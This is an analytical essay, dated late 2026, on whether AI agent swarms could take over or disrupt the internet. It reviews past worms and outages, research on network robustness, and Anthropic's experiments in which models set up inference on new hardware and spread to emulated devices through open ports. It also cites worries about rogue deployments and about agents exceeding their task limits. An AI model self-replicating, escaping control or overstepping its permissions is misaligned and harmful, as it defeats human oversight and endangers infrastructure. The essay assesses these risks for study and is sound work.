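As of December 2026 Amodei's window has not opened, so the lack of a takeover this autumn tells us nothing about whether he was right. The November outages don't help his case either, since investigators traced the best-documented ones to ordinary technical faults. The view does imply some things that people can check in 2027:

- **Around the beginning of March 2027**, agents at a leading AI company should be able to set up a rogue deployment inside it. This assumes that the researcher in Platformer wrote soon after METR published its report on 26 August.
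- **From 12 March 2027**, a swarm capable of a takeover could exist. This is the early end of Amodei's range, so a failure to find one in March would not count against him.
- **By 12 September 2027**, such a swarm should exist if his worry was well founded. In a realistic test, the best agents should then be able to seize a large and varied network of devices and hold it while skilled defenders try to clean it. If they clearly fail, the worry was at least premature.

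Amodei's warning did not include a test, so the one in the last item is only a reasonable reading of what he wrote. A real incident would be stronger evidence than any test. The clearest example would be a botnet that agents built without orders, that was larger than KimWolf and that survived a serious attempt to take it down. A botnet that criminals built with AI's help would show that AI makes attackers more capable, but not that agents choose such targets themselves.

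Outsiders now have a better chance of learning about a rogue deployment. Amodei's plan calls for evaluators from other organisations to have the same sort of access as employees and to report incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with these evaluators.

If September 2027 passes without a takeover, that would be harder to interpret. If the companies had slowed down, Amodei could credit the slowdown, while his critics could say there was never much to prevent. In the November essay, he writes that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The blogger thezvi, who worries more about AI than Amodei does, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimistic view of safeguards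 without really arguing for it.

A slowdown would also push the dates back. Amodei thinks laws may come too late, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime. He based his forecast of 6 to 12 months on the pace of development in September 2026. If that pace drops, a fair check of the forecast would have to measure what agents can do in September 2027 and allow for the delay.

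## The case that a takeover of the whole internet is far-fetched

Sceptics of Amodei's warning mostly accept that AI agents can break into computers. But they doubt that any number of break-ins could give them control of the whole internet, mainly because the internet is decentralised.

### What the sceptics object to

Internet traffic passes through millions of routers from different manufacturers, running different operating systems, and Vishal Misra told CBS News that this "diversity is a defense". To take over a router, an attacker needs a flaw in its software or a way to log in. A flaw in one maker's product usually affects only that product, and often only some versions. Misra adds that it makes no difference to the internet's design "whether the attacker is a person or a model". An AI agent would still have to find a way into each kind of equipment.

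Numa Dhamani's objection is about cost. She told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be expensive and nearly impossible even for AI agents, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Her question about what "take over" means in operation matters here too. Controlling a web camera well enough to send junk traffic is far easier than controlling the routers of a large carrier, whose engineers watch them day and night. An attacker could hold millions of cameras without holding a single carrier. (A swarm would also need a lot of computing power, which is a separate objection.)

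Greg Notch, head of technology at the security company Expel, told Sabin that anyone can invent science-fiction plots "if you don't have to show your predicates or the rest of ...". This is a fair criticism of Amodei's essay. Amodei assumes that a swarm could build and keep a botnet, but he doesn't explain which devices it would seize or how it would get from one kind of device to another. That doesn't make a takeover impossible, but it leaves outsiders with very little to check.

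Some sceptics also think the July attack is weaker evidence than it looks. In the Associated Press article that Gulf News carried, Misra called the security of the test environment "extremely lax" and said the agents communicated because they had been rewarded for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, blamed negligence rather than extraordinary ability. If they are right, the attack is weak evidence of how agents would fare against a well-run carrier. It may still be useful evidence about cheap cameras and home routers, where lax security is common.

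Gary Marcus accepts that agents might cut off one region but doubts they could paralyse the whole internet. A large part of the difference is the number of independent organisations an attacker has to defeat. A power station has one operator, but cutting off the world would mean defeating thousands, many of whom would see the first failures and start protecting themselves.

### How the internet has held up

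The record of past attacks is a better test of the structural argument than the aims of the internet's designers. People often support the argument by saying that the US military designed the internet to survive a nuclear war, but CircleID's *The Fragile Network* calls this a myth. The computer scientists who dominated the early days of ARPANET, the research network that came before the internet, mainly wanted to share time on expensive computers.

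The oldest case is the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it on 2 November 1988, and it spread overnight. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of those then online, though that figure began as a guess. The worm destroyed no files, but it installed itself on the same machines repeatedly until they could do little else. It ran on only two families of computers, both using versions of the Unix operating system, and other kinds kept working. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and sent out fixes within a couple of days. The fixes took longer to reach some sites because they had disconnected from the network for safety.

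SQL Slammer was much faster. It began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft database software for which Microsoft had already released a patch. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Within 10 minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses, and the true number was probably higher.

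Slammer did its damage by filling connections with its own traffic. Many sites lost their connections, cash machines failed and airlines cancelled flights. Most of the large carriers that form the internet's backbone seem to have stayed stable. Within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. This eased the congestion but did not limit the infection, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. The journal article *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) judged the human response ineffective.

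Both sides can cite Slammer. Well over 100 million computers were online by 2003, so the worm infected fewer than one in a thousand, and its traffic was so heavy that it slowed its own spread. But that traffic also made the worm easy to detect. If Slammer had stopped sending it after ten minutes, the result would have been a small takeover of the kind Amodei fears. Moore and colleagues estimated that defenders would then probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

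Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), three of the same researchers, had already warned in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that attackers could rapidly gain control of vast numbers of machines, then use them to flood services, steal information or disrupt the network in subtler ways. Slammer confirmed their warning about speed, but it could not show whether an attacker would keep control of the machines for long, because its author never tried to use them.

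Attacks on the DNS root target a part of the internet that everybody shares. In October 2002 attackers flooded all 13 root servers at once, sending each one 50 to 100 megabits per second, according to the operators' report summarised in *Root server DoS revisited* (van Beijnum, 2003). Operators could not quickly filter out the traffic because its source addresses were hard to recognise as fake. Gregory (2022) gives the total as about 900 megabits per second, which a single fast home connection can carry today.

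As many as seven of the 13 servers reportedly went offline. *Internet Survives Massive DDoS Attack* (Fisher, 2002) says the attack lasted about two hours, while Gregory gives one hour. Gregory also says it caused widespread outages, but accounts from closer to the event don't support this. Fisher's sources saw little or no noticeable change, and CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, described the effect on users as slight in *Nameserver DoS Attack October 2002*.

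By 2015 the operators had spread the root over more than 500 sites. Most of the 13 root identities used anycast, in which many sites announce the same address and BGP routes each lookup to a nearby one. On 30 November 2015 a flood of lookups hit most of the identities for 160 minutes, and a second flood the next day lasted an hour. *Anycast vs. DDoS* (Moura, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) puts the peak at one identity at about five million lookups per second, more than 100 times its normal load.

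Losses varied widely between root server identities, from about 1% of lookups at some to 95% at others, and a few unrelated services were disrupted because they shared facilities with root servers. *Pinpointing Delay and Forwarding Anomalies Using Large-Scale Traceroute Measurements* (2016) reports separate measurements in which the networks hosting one identity, K, dropped only a few packets and some of its sites behaved normally throughout. The Root Server Operators' *Events of 2015-11-30* (2015) mentions no known reports of errors visible to users. Resolvers either had the answers stored or could query another root server. The disruption ended when the floods stopped, and the operators thought it unrealistic to trace the source.

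This is good evidence for diversity, because the root's operators run different systems on purpose. But a 160-minute flood is far too short to outlast resolvers' stored answers. Neither the 2002 nor the 2015 attack shows what would happen if most of the root were unreachable for a week.

Moura and colleagues also describe a choice that makes defence difficult. An overloaded site can stay open and absorb the flood, so that users near it lose service but other sites are safe. Or it can withdraw its route, which sends both the genuine lookups and the attack to other sites. Suppose a service has two small sites and one ten times as large. The small sites should withdraw if the large one can handle the whole flood, but if it can't, withdrawing would only spread the failure. Operators may choose wrongly because they can't see how big the flood is once traffic exceeds their capacity, and faked addresses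 hide where it comes from. An attacker who watched their response could also try to push them into the wrong choice.

The Mirai botnet did far more visible harm in October 2016. At its peak, it consisted of about 600,000 everyday devices such as home routers and cameras. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, the people behind it were attacking Sony's PlayStation Network and in the process hit Dyn, one of the largest DNS providers in the United States. Amazon, PayPal, Reddit, Twitter and other sites became unreachable for many users in the US and parts of Europe. The attack came in waves on 21 October, and Dyn had restored service by the end of the day.

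Engadget says that the attack on Dyn "broke much of the internet", but on the earlier scale of outcomes it counts as the failure of one large provider. DNS lookups failed, while the sites' own servers and the networks between them and their users kept running. Attackers also flooded the DNS root servers, but the root had 13 separate services and long-lasting stored answers. Many of Dyn's customers depended on Dyn alone, and stored answers for individual sites usually expire much sooner. The diversity of DNS services protected users only where somebody had arranged for a second service to take over.

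### Whether the internet has hubs

Physicists have studied how many parts an attacker would have to remove before a network fell apart. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared networks whose members have about the same number of links with "scale-free" networks, where most members have very few links and a few hubs have a great many. In a scale-free network, the share of members with k links falls roughly as k to the power of −γ. For the internet, the paper used a γ of 2.48, so members with twice as many links are about 5.6 times as rare.

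They removed members from computer models of both kinds, either at random or starting with the best connected. In the scale-free model, removing 5% at random did not change the average distance, in links, between the remaining members. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it, and removing the top 18% broke the network into pieces. This is because a random failure nearly always hits a member with few links, whereas a deliberate attacker would target the ones with the most.

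They then tried the same thing on a map of the real internet, with 6,209 autonomous systems. Removing 2.5% at random had no effect, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average distance between networks. Removing about 3% of the best-connected, or some 190 networks, broke the map into fragments. This seemed to show that the internet, though resilient to random failures, is vulnerable to anyone with a list of its largest networks.

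Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, replied that engineers don't build router networks that way. A router can handle only so many packets per second, so it can serve a few very fast links or many slow ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so operators combine their customers' traffic near the edge of the network and carry it over as few long-distance links as possible. The routers in the core therefore have few links, each very fast. Routers with many links sit near the edge, where losing one affects only the customers connected to it. Doyle and colleagues found this pattern in Abilene, an American academic network whose operators published its full layout, and say that measurements of commercial networks are consistent with it.

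To show how much the layout matters, the researchers built small model networks with the same list of link counts but different connections. They scored each layout by multiplying the link counts at the two ends of every link, adding up the products and dividing by the highest total possible, so a high score means that hubs connect to other hubs. The most hub-like layout scored 1 and the one modelled on Abilene scored 0.34. The Abilene-like network could carry more than 100 times as much traffic, and even after losing many of its most important routers it performed better than the hub-like one did intact. So a few members with very many links are not enough to make a network fragile, because fragility also depends on where those members sit.

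This refutes the idea of an Achilles' heel among routers, but it doesn't fully answer the earlier paper. Albert and colleagues tested a map of whole networks, called autonomous systems, whereas Doyle and colleagues studied the routers inside them. Removing one autonomous system from the map removes an entire carrier, possibly with thousands of routers. In *The Internet is not scale-free*, sgorman1 (2005), a contributor to a mailing list for network operators, accepted that the scale-free model had failed but had not yet seen the empirical work refuted. *Network Robustness Revisited* (2022) notes that experts know the caveats to the original result, but that these have received far less attention than the result itself.

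Even on the more alarming map, an attacker would have to knock out about 2,500 of today's best-connected networks at roughly the same time. That figure assumes the 3% threshold still holds, which is far from certain. Attacking the networks one by one would be very hard, but the task would be easier if they all had the same flaw.

### Flaws that many networks share

The best reply to the sceptics is in Doyle and colleagues' own paper. They argue that the internet copes very well when parts "fail off", meaning they stop working and disappear, because its protocols detect the loss and reroute traffic. But they say it is extremely fragile when parts are "failing on", meaning they keep running but do harm, especially if somebody has hijacked the mechanisms that keep the network working. Their examples include worms and denial-of-service attacks. A botnet takes over devices without removing them,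 so routing around missing parts does not protect against it.

Separate networks also run a lot of the same software. Slammer infected machines in the United States, South Korea, China and many other countries because unrelated organisations had installed the same Microsoft product. Rahul Madduluri, head of technology at the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. His company has a commercial interest in such warnings, but a faulty update from another security company in 2024 had already shown how far one supplier's mistake can spread.

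Mergers may be making this worse. Satchell (2025), in *How Consolidation is Eroding Internet Resilience*, argues that fewer organisations now administer the internet's nodes, so one mistake disables several of them. He sees consolidation among equipment makers as a related problem. His post is an opinion on an operators' mailing list and doesn't measure the effect. Still, it points to a gap in Misra's argument, because the risk depends on how many devices share vulnerable code, which can't be learned by counting manufacturers.

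Even a flaw shared by many devices gives an attacker only part of the internet. In an invented example, each newly found flaw gives an attacker access to a random 2% of the world's devices. One flaw would be a disaster for the owners of those devices, but the attacker would need about 35 to reach half of all devices and about 114 to reach nine-tenths, all before anyone repaired the flaws. Taking over "much of" the internet is therefore far easier than taking over all of it. A large fall in the time and money needed to find and use each flaw could prove the sceptics wrong.

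Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a 2017 study of Mirai, told Engadget that the botnet already worked on devices with different kinds of chips, but that people had to adapt it to each new kind, at least by recompiling it. He thinks it would be new for AI to do that work, though he doesn't believe Anthropic has demonstrated this convincingly. In his view AI will "change the economics between attackers and defenders" without allowing attackers to do anything fundamentally new. If so, the diversity of devices still makes attacks take more work, but AI may make that work easier.

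The lack of a central switch can also help the attacker. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in October that a self-copying AI would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to shut off. Defenders would have to clean up one network at a time, with the same problems of cooperation that an attacker faces. According to Engadget, internet companies had great success during the Mirai outbreak when they told customers about infections and limited their connections to a short list of safe sites.

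None of these attacks stopped the whole internet, and the worst disruption lasted hours or days. This strongly supports the sceptics' case against a worldwide shutdown. It supports their case against a takeover less, because Slammer reached nearly every machine it could infect before anyone responded, and Mirai held hundreds of thousands of devices without disturbing most of their owners. Still, no attacker in these cases controlled more than a small part of the internet, except perhaps Morris, when the internet was tiny.

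None of these attacks involved an adaptive AI either. The two worms were fixed programs, and Slammer contained programming errors that its author never corrected. The 2015 floods used queries for a single domain name on each day, which made them easier for operators to filter. People changed Mirai by hand. In several cases, defenders recovered partly because the attack stayed the same long enough for them to understand it. A swarm that changed its methods as defenders responded could remove that advantage, though it would still be limited by bandwidth and the number of devices it could break into. Nobody has yet seen operators across many networks fight an attacker of that kind.

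## The case that smaller disruptions are the real danger

Some specialists think asking about the whole internet distracts from smaller outages that would still be disastrous. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that something like the July attack could happen on a bigger scale, and that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". People who hold this view can agree with sceptics that a complete takeover is far-fetched and still be very worried about AI agents.

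Vardi's larger worry is that an out-of-control AI will cause an industrial disaster, which he thinks could happen without the AI planning any harm. An agent told to collect data might break into websites to get it, and one told to test security might test it by breaking it. A person would understand the unspoken limits of such a task, but Vardi thinks AI lacks the common sense to.

Rahul Madduluri's point that a few widely used software suppliers would be enough also supports this case. Jack Nelson, head of information security at the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that a swarm needn't be perfect, because thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause "meaningful disruption". Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND told CBS News that AI could carry out attacks that widely disrupt internet access.

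None of them estimates how likely this is, and no AI agents are known to have taken down a large provider. The best evidence comes from three accidents in 2024 and 2025, in which one company's mistake stopped work at a great many others. These accidents are a good test of whether failures at a few suppliers would be enough to cause widespread disruption, but they are much weaker evidence about industrial disasters.

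### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches a company's computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of this software (the "sensor") runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early when the computer boots. It can therefore catch malicious programs that also start early, but a serious error in it can crash the whole computer.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because in testing and in the first four updates the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked for a value there. On 19 July the company sent out an update that required a particular value in that field. The sensor tried to read an input that didn't exist, and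 Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) adds that a checking program had approved the update because it was also written for 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike sent the faulty file out widely without first trying it on a small group of customers. The fault did not spread from one computer to another. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), computers were at risk if they had a recent version of the sensor and were online between 04:09 UTC and 05:27 UTC. The company withdrew the file at 05:27.

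In those 78 minutes the update crashed about 8.5 million devices, or less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That is only about twice the highest estimate for the Aisuru and KimWolf botnets, but the crashed devices were Windows computers rather than web cameras. Microsoft attributes the broad economic and social effects to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises that run many critical services. The share of devices an attacker controls is therefore a poor guide to the damage an attack would do.

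Recovery took much longer than 78 minutes because many computers crashed each time they started, before they could download the corrected file. Some managed to download it after a restart. On others, somebody had to remove the bad file by hand, and a computer with an encrypted disk might need a recovery key first. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* calls the remedy "almost too simple", but staff had to apply it to each computer unless they could automate the work. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) dates the company's own automated repairs to 22 July. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% of sensors were back online. That was close to a full recovery, since the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

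### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power, storage and databases from groups of data centres called regions. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, its Northern Virginia region lost the DNS addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that many customers and many other AWS services depend on.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces this to a timing fault. One program regularly draws up a new plan of which addresses to publish. Three copies of a second program, in separate locations, apply the plans, so that the work can continue if one copy fails. That night one copy was unusually slow. While it was still working through an old plan, another copy applied a newer one and started deleting outdated plans. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the other copy deleted that old plan as outdated,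 along with every address in it. The fault could not have occurred with only one copy running.

Engineers found the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after a little over two and a half hours. But the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours because other systems had fallen behind. AWS uses short-term leases to track the physical servers that host its customers' virtual computers, and it needs DynamoDB to renew the leases. Many had expired by the time DynamoDB returned. The management system then tried to renew so many that they timed out again before it could finish, and the new attempts made the queue longer.

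AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which cleared the queue. New virtual computers then started before their network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks treated them as faulty and removed working capacity from service until engineers switched off the automatic removal.

AWS gives no total for the services affected. Converge Digest counts more than 75 of AWS's own, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* says that thousands of sites and apps crashed or worked badly, including Signal and Snapchat. Virtual computers that were already running kept working, which must have spared some customers. Some customers far from Virginia also had trouble. In every region, users with one common type of login couldn't query Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, for about an hour and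 a half. For almost three hours, customers couldn't open support cases because the support system, after moving to another region as designed, blocked legitimate users.

The Pragmatic Engineer complains that AWS's account doesn't explain why the repair took so long, and mentions a claim by The Register that staff who knew the systems thoroughly had left the company. The lack of a recovery procedure explains part of the delay, but AWS doesn't say why it had none.

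### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a change to database permissions. According to Cloudflare (2025), a query that compiled a list of signals for recognising bots then began to return duplicates. The list grew from about 60 entries to more than the 200 that Cloudflare's traffic software could accept. The software crashed, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare outage analysis* (2025) confirms from outside measurements that servers were returning errors while the network connections still worked.

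Cloudflare says most of its core traffic stopped flowing, but doesn't say how many sites failed. Customers on an older version of the software saw no error pages, but the system scored every visitor as a bot, so customers that blocked bots may have turned real people away.

Cloudflare first suspected an attack, and its engineers wondered whether the Aisuru botnet was responsible. The company generated a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of the files were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence.

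Once engineers had found the cause, the repair was fairly quick, because Cloudflare's servers could still receive files. They sent out an earlier version of the list and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing again just over three hours after the first failures, and the last services recovered after nearly six. (A later post, Cloudflare (2026), puts the period of significant failures at about two hours and ten minutes.) Removing a bad file fixed both the Cloudflare and CrowdStrike outages, but the CrowdStrike repair took days instead of hours, mainly because its customers had lost contact with the computers they needed to repair.

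On 5 December Cloudflare had a second outage, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. The company had again sent a configuration change to its whole network at once.

### How much of the web relies on one company

Cloudflare is the largest provider of reverse proxies, services that stand between a website and its visitors to speed up delivery and block attacks. At the end of 2025, 20.9% of all websites used it for this, while W3Techs (2025) put Amazon CloudFront, Fastly and Akamai at 3.3% combined. Cloudflare's share had risen to 23.9% by July 2026, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026), so the two outages evidently did not cause a lasting loss of customers.

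The same December survey found that 74.5% of websites used none of the reverse proxies that W3Techs monitors. This makes the web look less concentrated than news coverage of an outage might suggest. Reverse proxy use is also less concentrated among the most popular sites. In March 2026, Cloudflare served 82.4% of all sites whose reverse proxy was known, but 63.4% of those in the top 1,000, according to W3Techs (2026).

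A January survey, W3Techs (2026), found that 60% of the websites that used Cloudflare's reverse proxy also used its DNS service. A site owner who wants to bypass a broken proxy normally changes the site's DNS records. During the November outage, most customers could not log in to the dashboard where they would have done this, because the login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that had also failed. They had no other quick way to make the change unless they had prepared one.

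W3Techs counts a hobby blog the same as a bank. Its figures measure how many websites use a service, rather than how much traffic or essential work would stop if the service failed. They also leave out suppliers like CrowdStrike, whose software can be critical to hospitals and airlines but isn't part of a website.

### From accident to attack

In all three accidents, the harmful change came from the provider itself and spread through its systems for distributing changes. The accidents are good evidence that a single failure can spread very widely, but they don't show that an outsider could cause one. An attacker would first have to get into those systems or find another way to reach the same machines.

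CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) argues that an outsider could not have used the July bug to take control of a computer, because the bug let the sensor read the wrong piece of memory but gave no way to write to memory or run other code. The company says two outside security firms also examined the question. It also says the sensor accepts updates only from a server with the right digital certificate, then checks each file against a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents.

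These protections should stop someone who impersonates CrowdStrike. They would probably do much less against someone who broke into its release system, since the malicious file would then come from the right server with a matching fingerprint. Madduluri's argument depends on how hard such a break-in is, and the accidents provide no evidence about that. The RubyGems attack shows that AI agents will target software suppliers, but outsiders can submit packages to RubyGems, and a large security company's release system should be far better defended.

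If an attacker did get in, the damage could last longer than in any of these accidents. Cloudflare restored an earlier version of its file, and nobody tried to put the bad one back. An attacker might lock engineers out, damage backups or strike again as soon as service returned. They could also hit several providers at once. In July 2024 Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and worked with AWS and Google on the response. Those companies would have less help to offer if their own systems were failing too.

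Attackers, though, have to avoid detection while they prepare, whereas a faulty update comes from a provider that its customers already trust. Attackers may also lose control of the computers they crash.

An accident can also give attackers an opening. CrowdStrike's hub lists criminals who used the confusion in July 2024 to spread malicious software, some of it disguised as a recovery manual or an update to the sensor. After Cloudflare's outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies about their improvised workarounds, such as who had approved emergency DNS changes and whether staff had moved work to personal devices. A swarm that watched for outages could exploit these openings without causing the outages itself.

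Vardi's worry depends less on whether an outage is an accident or an attack. An agent that maintains a provider's systems might have permission to change settings everywhere, so it could cause a large outage without breaking in. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, told CBS News that any organisation that connects powerful agents to sensitive systems without effective isolation may be creating an entry point for "catastrophic failure". However, none of the three companies blamed an AI agent for its outage, and investigators traced the best-documented outages of November 2026 to ordinary faults.

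Nelson's scenario doesn't need one supplier whose failure reaches everybody, because thousands of agents could cause many smaller failures at the same time. The CrowdStrike repairs suggest that this could be serious, because the main shortage was of people who could get to each computer. But one remedy worked for all those machines. Nobody knows how well companies would cope if thousands of them needed different repairs in the same week.

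### What the providers have changed

The best reply to this view is that providers have learned from the accidents. CrowdStrike now releases this type of update in stages, starting with a small test group and checking the effects before going further, and lets customers choose when and where to install it. The company has also added checks for the mismatch that caused the crash, including automated tests that use a non-wildcard value in every field.

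AWS switched off the faulty DNS automation worldwide and promised to correct the timing fault before turning the automation back on. It said it would cap the capacity that a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail. It also planned to test the recovery process that had failed when its queue grew too long.

Cloudflare's programme, the largest, finished in April 2026. The company says that it now rolls out most internal configuration changes gradually, with automatic monitoring, and restores the old settings if something goes wrong. If the traffic software receives a file it can't read, it should continue with the last good one. Some systems now run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and changes go to free customers first. Cloudflare also gave its staff backup ways to log in to 18 key services, because its own security tools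 had slowed the repairs. More than 200 people practised using them in a drill on 7 April.

These changes address what went wrong in all three accidents and would probably have made them much smaller, but most of the evidence that they work comes from the companies themselves. Configuration mistakes continued while Cloudflare's programme was under way. Cloudflare reported that an automated error at its Miami data centre in January 2026 sent out BGP routes that should have stayed private.

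A staged release works best against a fault that appears immediately. The CrowdStrike update of 19 July would have failed in the first small group, but the mismatch behind it had gone unnoticed for nearly five months, through four successful updates. An attacker could build in a similar delay, so that a harmful change seemed to work normally until it had reached everyone.

Waiting between stages also leaves customers exposed for longer when the update is itself a defence. Cloudflare rushed out its December change to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. If AI helps attackers exploit new flaws sooner, providers will face more pressure to send fixes everywhere at once, which is how the outages at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare began.

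## Whether AI models could keep running and spreading outside data centres

A hijacked web camera can't run a large AI model, so the agents in Amodei's scenario would need computing power from somewhere else. Several specialists think the scenario fails for this reason. John Thickstun of Cornell says capable models need data centres that few organisations have. Kevin Hamlen, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, says criminals lack the dedicated computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute calls computing power a "leash" that ordinary botnets never had.

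The objection that AI models could not keep running and spreading outside data centres rests on two claims. The first is that too little hardware outside data centres can run a capable model. The second is that models lack the skill to find that hardware, break in and set themselves up there without help. Researchers tested both claims in 2026 and found them weaker than they sound, but did not refute either.

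### What it takes to run a model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 English words. Running a model to produce tokens, called inference, takes far less computing than training it, but the machine has to hold the model's weights in memory and read a large part of them for every token. At two bytes per weight, a model with 9 billion weights takes up 18 gigabytes. Storing the weights less precisely, at about half a byte each, reduces this to about 4.5 gigabytes but lowers the quality of the output somewhat.

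A cheap Android TV box has at most 4 gigabytes of memory. People can split a model among several boxes, but the boxes then have to exchange intermediate results for every token, which is slow. A "mixture of experts" model helps because it uses only a fraction of its weights for any one token.

Even so, household devices still cannot run the most capable models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. The developers of the leading closed models keep the weights on computers they control, so a swarm of those models would have to steal the weights before it could move elsewhere. Thickstun's objection therefore applies most strongly to the models that Amodei seems most worried about, and less strongly to smaller ones that anyone can download.

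### Anthropic's three experiments

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, by William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. Zhou and Freeman divide self-replication into five steps, listed in Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*: a model has to find a target machine, gain the right to run code on it, transfer its weights and supporting software, start inference there, and repeat the process from the new machine. Each of their three experiments covered only some of these steps.

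Zhou and Freeman tested whether cheap devices could run a medium-sized model. They linked 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B on them as if they were one computer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the combined speed as 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about 43 minutes, and an agent can easily need tens of thousands for one job. The researchers owned the boxes, so the experiment did not test whether an AI could get onto such hardware.

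Speed depends heavily on the devices, though. *Raspberry Pi 5 cluster runs Qwen3-30B-A3B at 15 tokens/s on CPU* (Mendoza, 2026) describes four small hobbyist computers that ran a slightly larger model of the same type almost 40 times as fast. Each had 16 gigabytes of memory and a fast wired connection to the others, and the company behind the project had carefully tuned the software. Nobody has independently reproduced the result. If it holds up, a few good small computers would be far more useful to a self-replicating AI than a houseful of TV boxes.

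In another experiment, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to get inference running on hardware it had not seen before. It succeeded on eight of nine types, including Nvidia's small Jetson Nano boards, Apple computers, a PC with a powerful graphics card and AMD's MI300X, a data-centre chip. Several of these are far more powerful than anything in a TV box or an oven.

The eight-out-of-nine figure also leaves out many failed attempts. According to Volný, the model's setup success rate was 45%, and rose to between 61% and 84% when it passed notes from one generation to the next. That increase may matter more than the headline figure because it required no retraining. A later copy could start with what earlier copies had learned about a particular kind of device.

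The remaining experiment came closest to actual spreading. Zhou and Freeman set up eight machines in Google's cloud, each imitating an Android device, and gave an agent access to the network. When the agent ran on GLM-5.2, it reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Tom's Hardware reports that none of the other open-weight models completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed the work. Some could ask a larger model for help but could not use that help well.

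GLM-5.2 was far too large for the machines and ran on a separate server throughout. It installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each machine. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* wrongly says that GLM-5.2 "copied itself" across them. The error matters because switching off the separate server would have stopped the spreading.

The researchers had also made the break-in trivial by leaving a maintenance port open on each machine that required no password. Researchers who studied the KimWolf botnet found that some cheap TV boxes leave the factory with the same weakness. On standard Android devices, however, the owner has to switch the port on, and newer versions also require approval of each connection.

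### What nobody has shown together

People fear that a single model could break into real devices, move its own weights onto them, run there and attack more devices. Anthropic's experiments divided this work among different models on different hardware. The model that could carry out the whole sequence didn't fit on the devices, and none of those that came closer to fitting could complete it.

Anthropic stressed that it had not demonstrated a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that the company did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres either. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic did not test the models against real security controls.

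The missing combination matters because a model can succeed at separate steps and still do very poorly on the whole sequence. If each of the five steps worked 80% of the time and a failure at any of them ended the attempt, the whole sequence would work only about a third of the time. A model that can retry would do better, but retries take time, and a replicator running on a TV box at 43 minutes per 1,000 tokens has too little of it.

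### Servers with a single graphics processor

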